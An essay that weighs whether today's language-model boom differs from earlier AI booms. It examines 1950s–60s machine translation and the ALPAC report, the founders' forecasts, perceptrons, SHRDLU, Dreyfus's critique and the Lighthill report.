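# Is this AI boom different? How close machines have come to human performance, 1954 to 2026

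## What does the claim that "this time is different" say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter, diagnosing an infection or holding a conversation. The field got its name in 1955 and has since gone through several booms, periods when expectations of AI and funding for it rise fast together. At least one boom ended in an AI winter, a 1980s term for a period when expectations have failed and funding and interest drop sharply. Observers often fit this history to a hype cycle, the supposed pattern in which a technology passes from inflated expectations through disappointment to ordinary use. The consulting firm Gartner draws the best-known version. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) placed generative AI, which produces text and images, just short of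 Gartner's peak of inflated expectations.

Language models drive the present boom. They are neural networks, programs that store what they have learned as the strengths of many numerical connections. Developers train them on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022, let people use a language model through a simple chat window and made the technology famous. Enthusiasts say that language models have ended AI's old pattern of promise and disappointment. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk thinks AI's importance is as obvious as the Industrial Revolution's should have been in early nineteenth-century Manchester.

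### The argument in steps

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. In earlier booms, researchers and their sponsors promised far more than their machines could do.
2. Today's systems perform near or above the level of people on many language tasks.
3. When machines are already that close to people, large expectations are reasonable.
4. So the disappointments of earlier booms are a poor guide to this one.

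The argument depends most on premise 3. Someone could accept every historical failure and every recent test score and still doubt that a machine that nearly matches people on a test will go on to do what its sellers promise. The argument also assumes that the earlier booms ended because the machines were far from human performance. If one of them ended for another reason, such as a hostile committee or a cheaper rival product, then near-human performance doesn't prevent the same thing from happening again.

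Premise 2 is a claim about measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Both the group and the conditions matter a good deal, because specialists would score very differently from first-year students on a medical examination, and the same specialist would score very differently with and without a textbook.

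### The booms so far

| Boom | Leading technique | Main payer | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954–1966 | Hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules | US military and intelligence agencies | A damning official report in 1966; American funding dried up |
| Early AI, 1956–1974 | Logic, search through possible steps, simple neural networks | US military, above all its research agency ARPA | A critical British report and tighter rules for US military research, both in 1973 |
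| Expert systems, 1980–1987 | If-then rules taken from human specialists | Companies, and governments in the US, Japan and Europe | Most customers could not maintain the systems; the market collapsed |
| Deep learning and language models, from 2012 | Neural networks trained on large amounts of data | Technology companies and investors | Still under way in 2026 |

Sources disagree about when the AI winters happened. An article in The Conversation on the history of AI booms starts the first winter in 1974 and the second in 1987. Senator ends the second in the mid-1990s. The historian Thomas Haigh wrote a series of columns on AI for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American society of computer scientists. In one of them, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, he argues that the 1970s were not a winter at all and that the later winter lasted two decades.

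In Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh also describes twentieth-century AI as mostly academic and government-funded, and present-day AI as mostly commercial and investor-funded. The 1980s had plenty of both government and investor money. A few officials could do great damage to the early field because a few agencies funded nearly all of it. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 and cites a figure of more than $252 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2024. Inflation accounts for only a small part of that difference. Research has shifted along with the funding. At the yearly conference of the American AI association, Senator counted one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title in 2022, and 264 in 2025.

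### The case for a real difference

Ari Schulman made the fullest popular statement of the argument in *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, which he wrote for The New Atlantis in the summer of 2023. Schulman had studied AI in the 2000s, come away disappointed, and then worked on Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s whose engineers write down everyday knowledge in logical form so that a computer can reason with it. He complains that anyone who examined how older AI worked found either a trick or an enormous amount of human labour spent on one narrow feat. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, needed a great deal of human tuning specifically to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, which it did in 1997.

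Schulman gives seven reasons to think the new systems are different, and the argument rests mostly on three of them. One is that the new systems are more general. No set of small changes would let Tesla's driving software run an air-traffic control centre or sit the entrance test for medical school. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, scored in the 80th or 90th percentile on nearly every major standardised academic test, and it could also write a sonnet or explain how to apply for a green card. The percentiles provide a rough human baseline because they compare GPT-4 with the people who took the tests.

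Another reason is natural language, meaning ordinary English or Arabic rather than code. Schulman's example is the question "How tall was the president when JFK was born?" When he worked on Cyc, search engines usually answered 49 feet, which is the elevation of Kennedy's birthplace, Brookline, Massachusetts. They associated words without regard to the sentence's grammar. Cyc could work out that the question was about Woodrow Wilson, who was 5 feet 11 inches tall. But a user first had to translate the question into Cyc's logical notation, and by the company's own count its staff had spent 2,000 person-years building the knowledge it drew on. ChatGPT answered the question when it was asked in plain English.

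Understanding a sentence can also depend on knowledge that it leaves unstated. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet", readers know that "it" means the raincoat because they know that a wet bathtub needs no special care. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that such knowledge might be a permanent obstacle to AI, since nobody could ever write all of it down. Schulman reports that ChatGPT typically interprets such sentences correctly, although nobody wrote the background knowledge down for it.

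His remaining reasons concern how the systems answer, learn and go wrong. In the past, people who looked inside an impressive program found that its ability was an illusion, or that it was real but brittle, narrow and laborious to build. Now, he argues, a general method of learning produces general abilities, so those abilities are less likely to be a trick. Part of his supporting explanation is weak. He rejects the charge that a chatbot is "glorified autocomplete" because older autocomplete predicted one or a few characters at a time, but language models also build their output piece by piece. Ball (2024) gave a better answer in the same magazine a year later, in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*. He pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results and so does more than imitate text.

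Schulman grants that scepticism stands on "very solid ground", because people have repeatedly announced the arrival of real AI since the 1950s. He also concedes that chatbots contradict themselves and invent sources, and that Cyc keeps an advantage wherever people must be able to check the reasoning. He holds that the new systems are not conscious and therefore not intelligent in the full sense, and claims only that the moment "might, just might" be real. The essay is a careful defence of premise 2, but it gives much less support to premise 3. An ability can be genuine even if the expectations attached to it don't come true, and Schulman names no revenue, number of jobs or date by which anyone could judge those expectations.

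### The reply from 1958

The Conversation gives the usual reply, which is that people made similar claims about earlier machines. In 1958 the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network that sorted images into two categories, to lead to machines that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In 2023 researchers at Microsoft called GPT-4 "strikingly close to human-level performance". The resemblance is a good reason to distrust confident statements by people close to a new machine, but the two machines were plainly not equally far from human performance. The perceptron could give only two answers, while GPT-4 could pass examinations.

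The article also gives evidence about the machines themselves. ChatGPT struggled with sarcasm and idiom, and an image-recognition network mistook a school bus lying on its side for a snowplough 97% of the time. These observations count against premise 2, but they concern systems from 2024 or earlier, and we would need new tests to find out whether newer systems make the same mistakes.

According to the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), Jerry Kaplan, who co-founded one of the expert-system companies of the 1980s, told an audience in October 2025 that "it's different just like last time." Kaplan expects the bubble to burst. On the same stage, Adam Cheyer, a co-founder of the company behind the voice assistant Siri, called AI the most powerful tool humanity has ever created. Both could be right, because Kaplan was predicting what will happen to the money and Cheyer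 was judging the technology.

### Three things that could be different

"Different" can mean that the machines will do what their makers promise, that governments and companies will keep supporting research, or that investors will get their money back. People tend to treat these as one claim, but in the past some of them have repeatedly proved true when others did not.

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, declared that machines would duplicate the problem-solving powers of the brain within a decade. They did not. Yet Haigh found that the AI interest group of the American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, during the years that others call the first winter. Membership measures interest, not grants, and Haigh allows that the few famous laboratories may have suffered. Still, membership nearly tripled in five years, so the field kept a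 good deal of support after Simon's prediction failed.

The expert-system industry of the 1980s failed even though some of its software worked. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to turn customers' orders into manufacturing specifications, and claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, and the market for the software collapsed. Research on neural networks continued through the AI winter that followed, under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and the present boom grew out of that research.

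Investors can lose money on a technology that transforms a country. Smith (2025), in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, gives the example of the American railroads. They proved more useful than their boosters of the 1860s had imagined, but the benefits came too slowly to repay the loans, and in 1873 the defaults set off a banking crisis. Railroad mileage kept growing, and fifteen years after the crash the Sears catalogue began using the railroads to change how Americans shopped. Smith contrasts this with virtual reality, which Meta spent $77 billion on and most people turned out to have no use for. He adds that AI could work and pay off quickly but still earn little profit for the companies that build it, if competition drives down their margins.

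The internet boom left a similar record. Duke University reports that the NASDAQ share index fell 76% after March 2000, and that fibre-optic networks which never paid off for many of their backers later made internet access cheap. Haigh concludes from such cases that investors in the hottest technologies are always disappointed. "Always" is too strong for a rule based on a handful of booms. In his own account of the 1980s, companies that sold relational databases thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the most successful businesses in the world, though few people would have called databases the hottest technology of that decade. Satell (2026), in *The AI “New Era” Illusion*, traces the investors' version of "this time is different" to the start of the twentieth century, when investors believed that the market had entered a "New Era" in which the old rules of finance no longer held.

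AI can also make money without fulfilling any grand promise. As a student, Schulman used a small neural network to match textbook titles to their Amazon listings. The program was brittle and led to nothing further, but it earned him referral fees.

### What would count as evidence

A historian would support premise 1, that earlier promises exceeded what the machines could do, by comparing dated promises with records of how the programs performed on inputs that nobody had picked for show. An earlier machine that matched people at a real task, in a boom that still failed, would be a problem for the whole argument. Expert systems are the obvious place to look for one. Edward Feigenbaum, their chief promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a capable professional.

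The best support for premise 2 is a high score on new tasks, compared with a human baseline from people whose skill and working conditions the testers describe. Scores that collapse after a change that people would handle easily count against it. Haigh tried such changes on ChatGPT with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. He wrote six versions, each with a word or two altered so that switching no longer helped. In one, the host's door revealed the car. ChatGPT recommended switching every time. This was one man's informal trial of a chatbot that has since had several successors, and he gives no human score for the altered puzzles, but the design is right because it separates solving a problem from recalling a famous answer.

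Checking premise 3 would require listing the tasks on which machines came close to people and counting how often the promised effects followed. In *This AI boom will also bust*, an essay that predates the chatbots, Hanson described the effects he would expect if a new technology were about to remake the economy: large new revenues across a very wide range of uses, and an unusually high rate of success among the firms that try it. He argued that self-driving vehicles that displaced most drivers over a few decades would still fall within the historical range of automation, and that another ten occupations of that size would have to be displaced in the same period to exceed it. The bust that Hanson expected "soon" had not come when Senator described AI as in the midst of a boom in January 2026, so Hanson's forecast has held up less well than his tests. Senator's figures on use by firms are mixed.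 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function, but by another count 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI are failing.

Whether the old disappointments are a poor guide also depends on what caused them. Some were caused by the machines' limits, as when expert systems failed on cases their rules did not cover, but others were not. According to Haigh, Britain's research council commissioned the critical report of 1973 to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh. In the same year, the US Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military use because legislators feared, after Vietnam, that the military was gaining too much power over the universities. A program that performed closer to the human level would not have removed that worry.

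## How close did early machine translation come to human translators?

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated Russian sentences into English, and the New York Times reported it on the front page the next day. IBM had built the system with linguists from Georgetown University. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, according to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004) by John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), includes some of the output. "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine" is typical, and five of the dozen or so sentences are about crude oil. Hutchins pointed out in *ALPAC* (1996) that the system was built only for a restricted set of sentences, so the demonstration did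 not show how well it would translate a page from an ordinary Russian journal.

Expectations still rose. According to the reference site History of Information, some participants claimed that machine translation would be solved within three to five years. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency funded a decade of research, mostly hoping to read Soviet documents. In 1962 the Georgetown project tried to produce usable translations. Human editors had to correct them, and ALPAC found that the corrected versions took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

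### A box in a pen

In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation himself, argued that the field's usual goal, fully automatic translation of high quality, was impossible. By high quality he meant only "the end product of an average human translator", mistakes included. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for a small child. Many languages have different words for the two, so a translator must choose. Grammar doesn't help, because both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. Readers choose the enclosure because they know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but small enough to fit in a playpen. Bar-Hillel couldn't imagine a program that had this knowledge. A machine would need a universal encyclopaedia as well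 as a dictionary, and he thought the idea of supplying one absurd.

Bar-Hillel also answered those who thought that most of the work was done. He held that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few remaining between the programs' rough output and the work of an experienced translator were the hardest. Suppose that a program gets nine words in ten right because those words have one usual translation or follow a rule of grammar, and that the rest are words like "pen", for which a bigger dictionary and more grammar are no use. We can't estimate from the 90% figure how long the rest will take, because the method that produced it may not be able to improve on it.

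Counts of errors from the 1960s partly support him. IBM classified the corrections that editors made to machine translations of four Russian articles. In three of them the editors made between 14 and 19 corrections per 100 words, and the largest class was words with several meanings. Many programs printed every possible translation of such words. One listed "wheat, pea, onion/bow, pine, beans" among the plants in an experiment, because the Russian word *luk* means both onion and bow. The order was different in a larger count by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, in which missing words made up 35% of 7,573 corrections. More than half of these were articles such as "the", which Russian lacks. By 1964 Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was writing of a "semantic barrier". He thought adequate translation would have to wait until machines could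 understand the text.

Bar-Hillel was wrong to call the goal impossible. Like Dreyfus, he assumed that somebody would have to write the knowledge down, and language models have since made that unnecessary. But his point about the order of the problems doesn't depend on that assumption.

### The rating experiment

Comparing machines with human translators required a way to measure translation quality. Miller and Beebe-Center (1956) surveyed possible methods in *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, such as asking several competent judges, but Pfafflin (1965) called the results of their attempt discouraging. ALPAC gave the task of measuring quality to one of its own members, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll.

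Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, compared six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines and living things. Human translators had produced three of them and computers the other three. He drew 144 sentences at random from four passages. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew science but no Russian rated the sentences for intelligibility, from 1 ("hopelessly unintelligible") to 9 ("perfectly clear and intelligible"). They read each sentence on its own, in random order, and no student saw two versions of the same one. Next they saw a careful reference translation and rated how much it added to what they had understood. If it added a great deal, the version they had read first had lost or distorted the meaning. Eighteen readers of Russian did the same with the original text in place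 of the reference. The students' average ratings for intelligibility were:

| Translation | Mean rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, dictated quickly | 8.21 |
| Human, dictated quickly by someone else | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C | 4.73 |

Both groups of raters scored every human translation significantly higher than every machine translation. The machines' sentences also took about twice as long to read and rate. One sentence was about what degree of automation entitles us to call a mechanism an automaton. Program C's version opened with "Any/which/some/what degree/power of the automation" and listed a slot machine as one possible meaning of "automaton". The students took 25 seconds to read and rate it, compared with 7 for the published human version. They gave it a 5, which meant that they could get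 the general idea "only after considerable study" but were then fairly confident that they had understood it. When they saw the reference, they found that it changed the meaning a great deal.

The human baseline was also flawed. Carroll found so many questionable renderings in the published translation that he hired two specialists to write the reference translation. One Russian sentence meant that by no means every machine may be called an automaton, but the published version read "each machine is far from being called an automaton". The students gave this mistranslation a high clarity rating of 8.33. Program A's version, "by far not every machine is called automatic machine", was clumsier but correct. Since the ratings of human and machine sentences overlapped, someone could have picked examples that made the machines look either nearly equal to people or hopeless.

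After twelve years of work, students rated the average machine translation about three-fifths of the way from the bottom of the scale to the average human translation. Researchers at Microsoft did not claim parity with human translators until 2018, and then only for news. The loss of American funding explains some of the delay, but Bar-Hillel's argument would lead us to expect the remaining progress to take much longer than the first three-fifths.

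Judging sentences in isolation may have made machine translation look worse than it was, since a reader who can see the whole page can work out that "onion/bow" in a list of vegetables means onion. It also hides mistakes that run across sentences, such as a pronoun of the wrong gender. A separate study by the American Institutes for Research, which tested how well people understood translated documents, suggests that the gap was real. Readers of physics texts were 21% slower with uncorrected machine translations than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

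### Time and money

ALPAC also compared speed and cost. The Air Force ran a working system in which human editors corrected a computer's draft, and the average document took 109 days. Outside contractors usually needed 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words, or about 75 days for an average-length document. The delays in the Air Force system came from editing, production and queues, so a faster computer would not have removed them.

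Corrected machine translation cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators and $33 for contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that sent texts to specialists working at home, charged the equivalent of about $22. Hutchins (2014) reports the committee's finding as "twice as expensive as human translation", but on these figures machine translation cost at most 1.7 times as much as human work, and less than the Air Force's own translators.

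Uncorrected output was much cheaper, at $7.63. To decide whether it was worth having, ALPAC took the readers' time into account:

Saving = cost of human translation − cost of machine translation − (readers × extra reading hours × cost of a reader's hour)

The first two terms gave a saving of about $14 per 1,000 words. Based on Carroll's result, ALPAC assumed that machine output took twice as long to read, which cost 80 cents per reader. Machine translation therefore lost money on any document with 18 or more readers, and one agency sent out 175 copies each of about 90% of its translations.

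This calculation is less reliable than it looks. Carroll's students were timed while rating isolated sentences, which is a different task from reading a report. Using the 21% from the comprehension study instead puts the break-even point between about 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether "21% slower" refers to time or speed. ALPAC also counted every copy as a reader, although it complained elsewhere that agencies were translating material nobody had asked to read. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the cost of misunderstanding a document, which could easily exceed a few dollars.

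Correcting machine output by hand wasn't clearly faster than translating from scratch. ALPAC had 23 people translate one passage and correct a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The four fastest translators were 34% slower when correcting than when translating, while the four slowest were 37% faster.

### Recommendations and funding

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also found little need for machine translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

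The committee also recommended that agencies fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting practical translations from it soon. It wanted them to support better and faster human translation too, with reliable tests of quality and modest machine aids. In a German military experiment, translators who used ordinary reference works had needed 66% more time on average than those who had a glossary made for the text. Some officials feared that the report would end all research on computers and language, so the committee's chairman, John Pierce, proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. That was more than the average of about $2 million a year that the government had been spending on machine translation.

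Machine translation lost its funding anyway. Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. Nelson (1967), writing in Science, thought the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But funding had started to fall before the report. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then rose to $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $680,000 in 1965, the year before the report came out. The Georgetown project had received no funding since 1963. A few groups continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975.

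The claim that earlier booms failed because machines fell far short of people is largely right about the collapse of machine translation. If people had been able to read the raw output as easily as a human translation, the last term of ALPAC's formula would have been zero, and the machine would have saved about $14 per 1,000 words for any number of readers. It would have been worth having even with thousands of translators looking for work.

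### Objections to ALPAC

Hutchins has made the fullest case against the report, though he agrees that the quality was poor and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical. He objects that the committee considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian and ignored commerce, industry and every other language. The objection has no bearing on Carroll's ratings, but it is a good one against the claim that nobody needed machine translation, because a surplus of Russian translators in Washington doesn't show what a manufacturer selling in ten countries needs.

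He also points out that ALPAC printed output from four systems without mentioning that two were experimental prototypes. The two working systems did little better. One produced "maritime piglets" for guinea pigs, and the other produced "cages of different fabrics" for cells of different tissues. ALPAC said the government had spent $20 million, but Hutchins thinks $12 or $13 million is nearer the truth, since much of the Air Force's money probably went on computer equipment. He still considers the results a poor return on the lower figure.

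The committee was least fair when summarising its own evidence. In one test, seven editors ranked five translations from the Joint Publications Research Service against five from the Air Force. ALPAC's main text calls the Service's translations "superior", but an appendix shows that the difference was not statistically significant. It also shows that the document ranked worst, which counted against the Air Force's machine system, was a human translator's rough draft.

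Hutchins's remaining complaint is that ALPAC printed the 1954 sentences after its samples of recent output and invited readers to notice that the older ones were easier to read. He calls this a major flaw, because a small system built for a fixed set of sentences will look better than a general one working on unprepared text. But the committee concluded that the early results had been "deceptively encouraging", and his own description of the demonstration supports that. His objection would be right if the committee had meant that the field was going backwards. In 1954 the program had to handle only the sentences it was built for, and the output read like English. When Carroll drew sentences at random from a book, readers spent twice as long on the machine's version as on a person's.

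## What did the founders of AI promise, and what could their programs do?

While linguists worked on translation, a smaller group of researchers tried to make computers reason. One of them, Herbert Simon, gave a talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had written it with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it the next year. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) forecast that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, computers would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

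These forecasts are better than most because they have a date. The one about chess came true in 1997, thirty years late. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. In a *Letter to the Editor* he offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. In their own *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) reported that he thought the forecasts "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered each charge.

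### Logic, chess and checkers

Simon's best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that he, Newell and the programmer Clifford Shaw wrote to find proofs in formal logic. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture on the field's history, quotes Simon's announcement of early 1956: "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." The program used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which logical steps to try. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic in which Whitehead and Russell had proved all 52 decades earlier. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all of them in under five minutes without heuristics, so the task did not require the "intuition" that Simon believed he could now program.

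Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the other examples from Simon's talk. One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon made his forecasts even though he warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

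Chess programs were a long way from the world championship. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon announced their own chess program and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would provide the power they still needed. A ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. Its reputation suffered little, because its makers published no account of its defeats. They had earlier called it good in the opening, and Dreyfus traces how others expanded this claim. By 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener was telling philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle of the game.

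Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program came closest to human performance. It looked ahead through the possible moves, scored the resulting positions on several features and chose the move that led to the best score. After Samuel added a way for it to learn, it beat a former champion of Connecticut. That is a small sample, but he was a skilled opponent playing the whole game. Samuel's success was a poor guide to how soon chess programs would do as well, even though both games use the same board and programs could search for moves in much the same way.

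### The combinatorial explosion

The difference is the number of possibilities. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. The opponent has about 35 replies to each, which makes about 1,225 positions after two moves, and every further move multiplies the total by about 35. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion.

| Moves ahead | Positions if the program tries all 35 moves | Positions if it tries only 3 |
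|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 81 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 729 |
| 10 | 2.8 million billion | 59,049 |

Looking ten moves ahead covers only five moves by each player. A computer that examined a million positions a second would need about 87 years to examine all the positions that could arise. A computer a thousand times as fast still could not look two moves further ahead in the same time, because two more moves mean 1,225 times the work.

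Heuristics offered a way round this. A program that considers only the three most promising moves at each step can easily look ten moves ahead, but it will miss any winning move that its rules of thumb rank fourth or lower. John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, wrote in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that chess programs usually lost because they had never examined the line of play that mattered, and seldom because they had misjudged a position they had reached.

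### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned from examples instead of relying on hand-written rules of thumb. The US Navy, which paid for the work, had forecast a conscious machine. The actual machine sorted images into categories and altered its connections whenever it got one wrong, according to The Conversation.

In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold and "no" if it isn't. Training changes the weights, but no amount of training lets the machine do some simple tasks. Suppose its inputs are two squares, each either black (1) or white (0), and it should output "yes" only when exactly one is black. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. To output "yes" when either square alone is black, it needs *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. To output "no" when both are white, which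 gives a total of 0, it needs *t* to be zero or more. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both are black.

A network with another layer of connections can do the task, but in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train one. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple networks have limits of this kind. According to a standard textbook, funding for neural networks soon fell to almost nothing.

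### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written for his 1971 MIT thesis, was the period's most impressive language program. A user typed questions and commands in English about a simulated table covered with coloured blocks, and the program typed replies and moved the blocks with a simulated robot arm. In a famous dialogue, Winograd asked whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing supporting it, and SHRDLU answered correctly. It could also work out what a pronoun referred to and point out when a question was ambiguous. Someone who read only this dialogue in 1971 could have believed that machines understood language almost as well as people did.

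Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue. He also said that SHRDLU had never worked reliably, even on the subject of blocks, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Nobody had tested it on random questions, as Carroll had tested translations on random sentences. The simplicity of the tabletop world also made the task much easier. Winograd could write separate code for each verb because people can do only a few things to a block, and SHRDLU could settle ambiguities by logical proof because its memory held every fact about its world. A program that had to interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen would have needed facts that nobody had typed in.

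### How bold were the founders?

Popular histories may exaggerate the promises. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) read the original sources when he studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that enthusiasm did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that some of the best-known quotations are less extreme or less reliable than people suppose.

Simon's most famous line, from 1960, was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser finds it milder in context, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But even if machines were better at every job, people would still have a comparative advantage in the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. Simon was therefore limiting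 what machines would be used for, not what they could do. Also in 1960, Communications of the ACM quotes him as expecting machines to be technically capable of replacing "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. He thought that more people would be wheelbarrow pushers and elephant drivers, and fewer would be scientists and executives.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The Conversation still attributes this forecast to him, but Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the reporter, Brad Darrach. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although a researcher at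 the laboratory said that nobody had demonstrated anything for Darrach.

Even if Minsky's denial is true, he was still a bold forecaster. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and nobody disputes that quotation.

Others in the field were more doubtful. On a panel in 1961, Minsky suggested that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. He was more willing to bet that it could read print faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired ALPAC, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. A 2015 Samsung phone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they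 ever came.

The earliest known survey of expert opinion dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field said when they expected machines with adult human-level intelligence. Of these, 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Nearly three-quarters were less optimistic than Simon had been in 1960. But by 1972 the respondents had seen a decade of disappointments, so we can't infer from the survey what they would have answered when the boom began.

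### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early criticism. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, had backed Newell and Simon's work. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its AI programme. Dreyfus compared the field to alchemy.

Dreyfus saw the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, for example, proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Pappus of Alexandria had found the same proof in about AD 300, but a well-known reviewer praised it as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that few experts would deny that machines would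 be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but by 1965 that forecast had failed.

Dreyfus explained the pattern by three abilities that people had and programs lacked. People can be dimly aware of a whole chessboard and notice the part that matters, without checking the possible moves one by one. They can tell the essential parts of a problem from the incidental ones, whereas programs resorted to trial and error. They also tolerate ambiguity, so they can use context to find the right meaning of a word without listing all the others. Each ability would let someone avoid the combinatorial explosion. He thought that programs for digital computers could not reproduce these abilities, and that progress in many areas would have to wait for an entirely different kind of machine.

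In his long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert complained that whenever Dreyfus couldn't imagine how a program might do something, Dreyfus took this as a reason to believe no program could. Papert was right about chess. Programs had reached the standard of English county club players by 1972, and Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, without the kind of awareness Dreyfus had in mind. But Dreyfus was a better judge of the methods of his own day. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading Dreyfus's paper he found it largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

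The error that Dreyfus described is now called the first-step fallacy, a term *Fortune* magazine was using by 1982. People commit it when a simple system works and they conclude that steady progress will lead from there to the full goal. For example, a chess program that tries every move does less than a billionth as much work to look four moves ahead as to look ten moves ahead, even though four moves seems like two-fifths of the way.

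Today's neural networks descend from the perceptron, so dismissing it in 1958 because it could only sort images into two categories would have been a mistake. But anyone who believed the Navy's forecast would have waited decades for a machine that could hold a conversation. Nobody could have told from the demonstration how much work remained, or that the next advance would depend on training networks with more layers.

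### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI as an outsider. It published his survey with replies from four academics as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and "building robots". He used "robots" to mean machines or programs that imitated human abilities without doing useful work. Researchers hoped that building them would connect the other two areas, but he thought this effort had failed.

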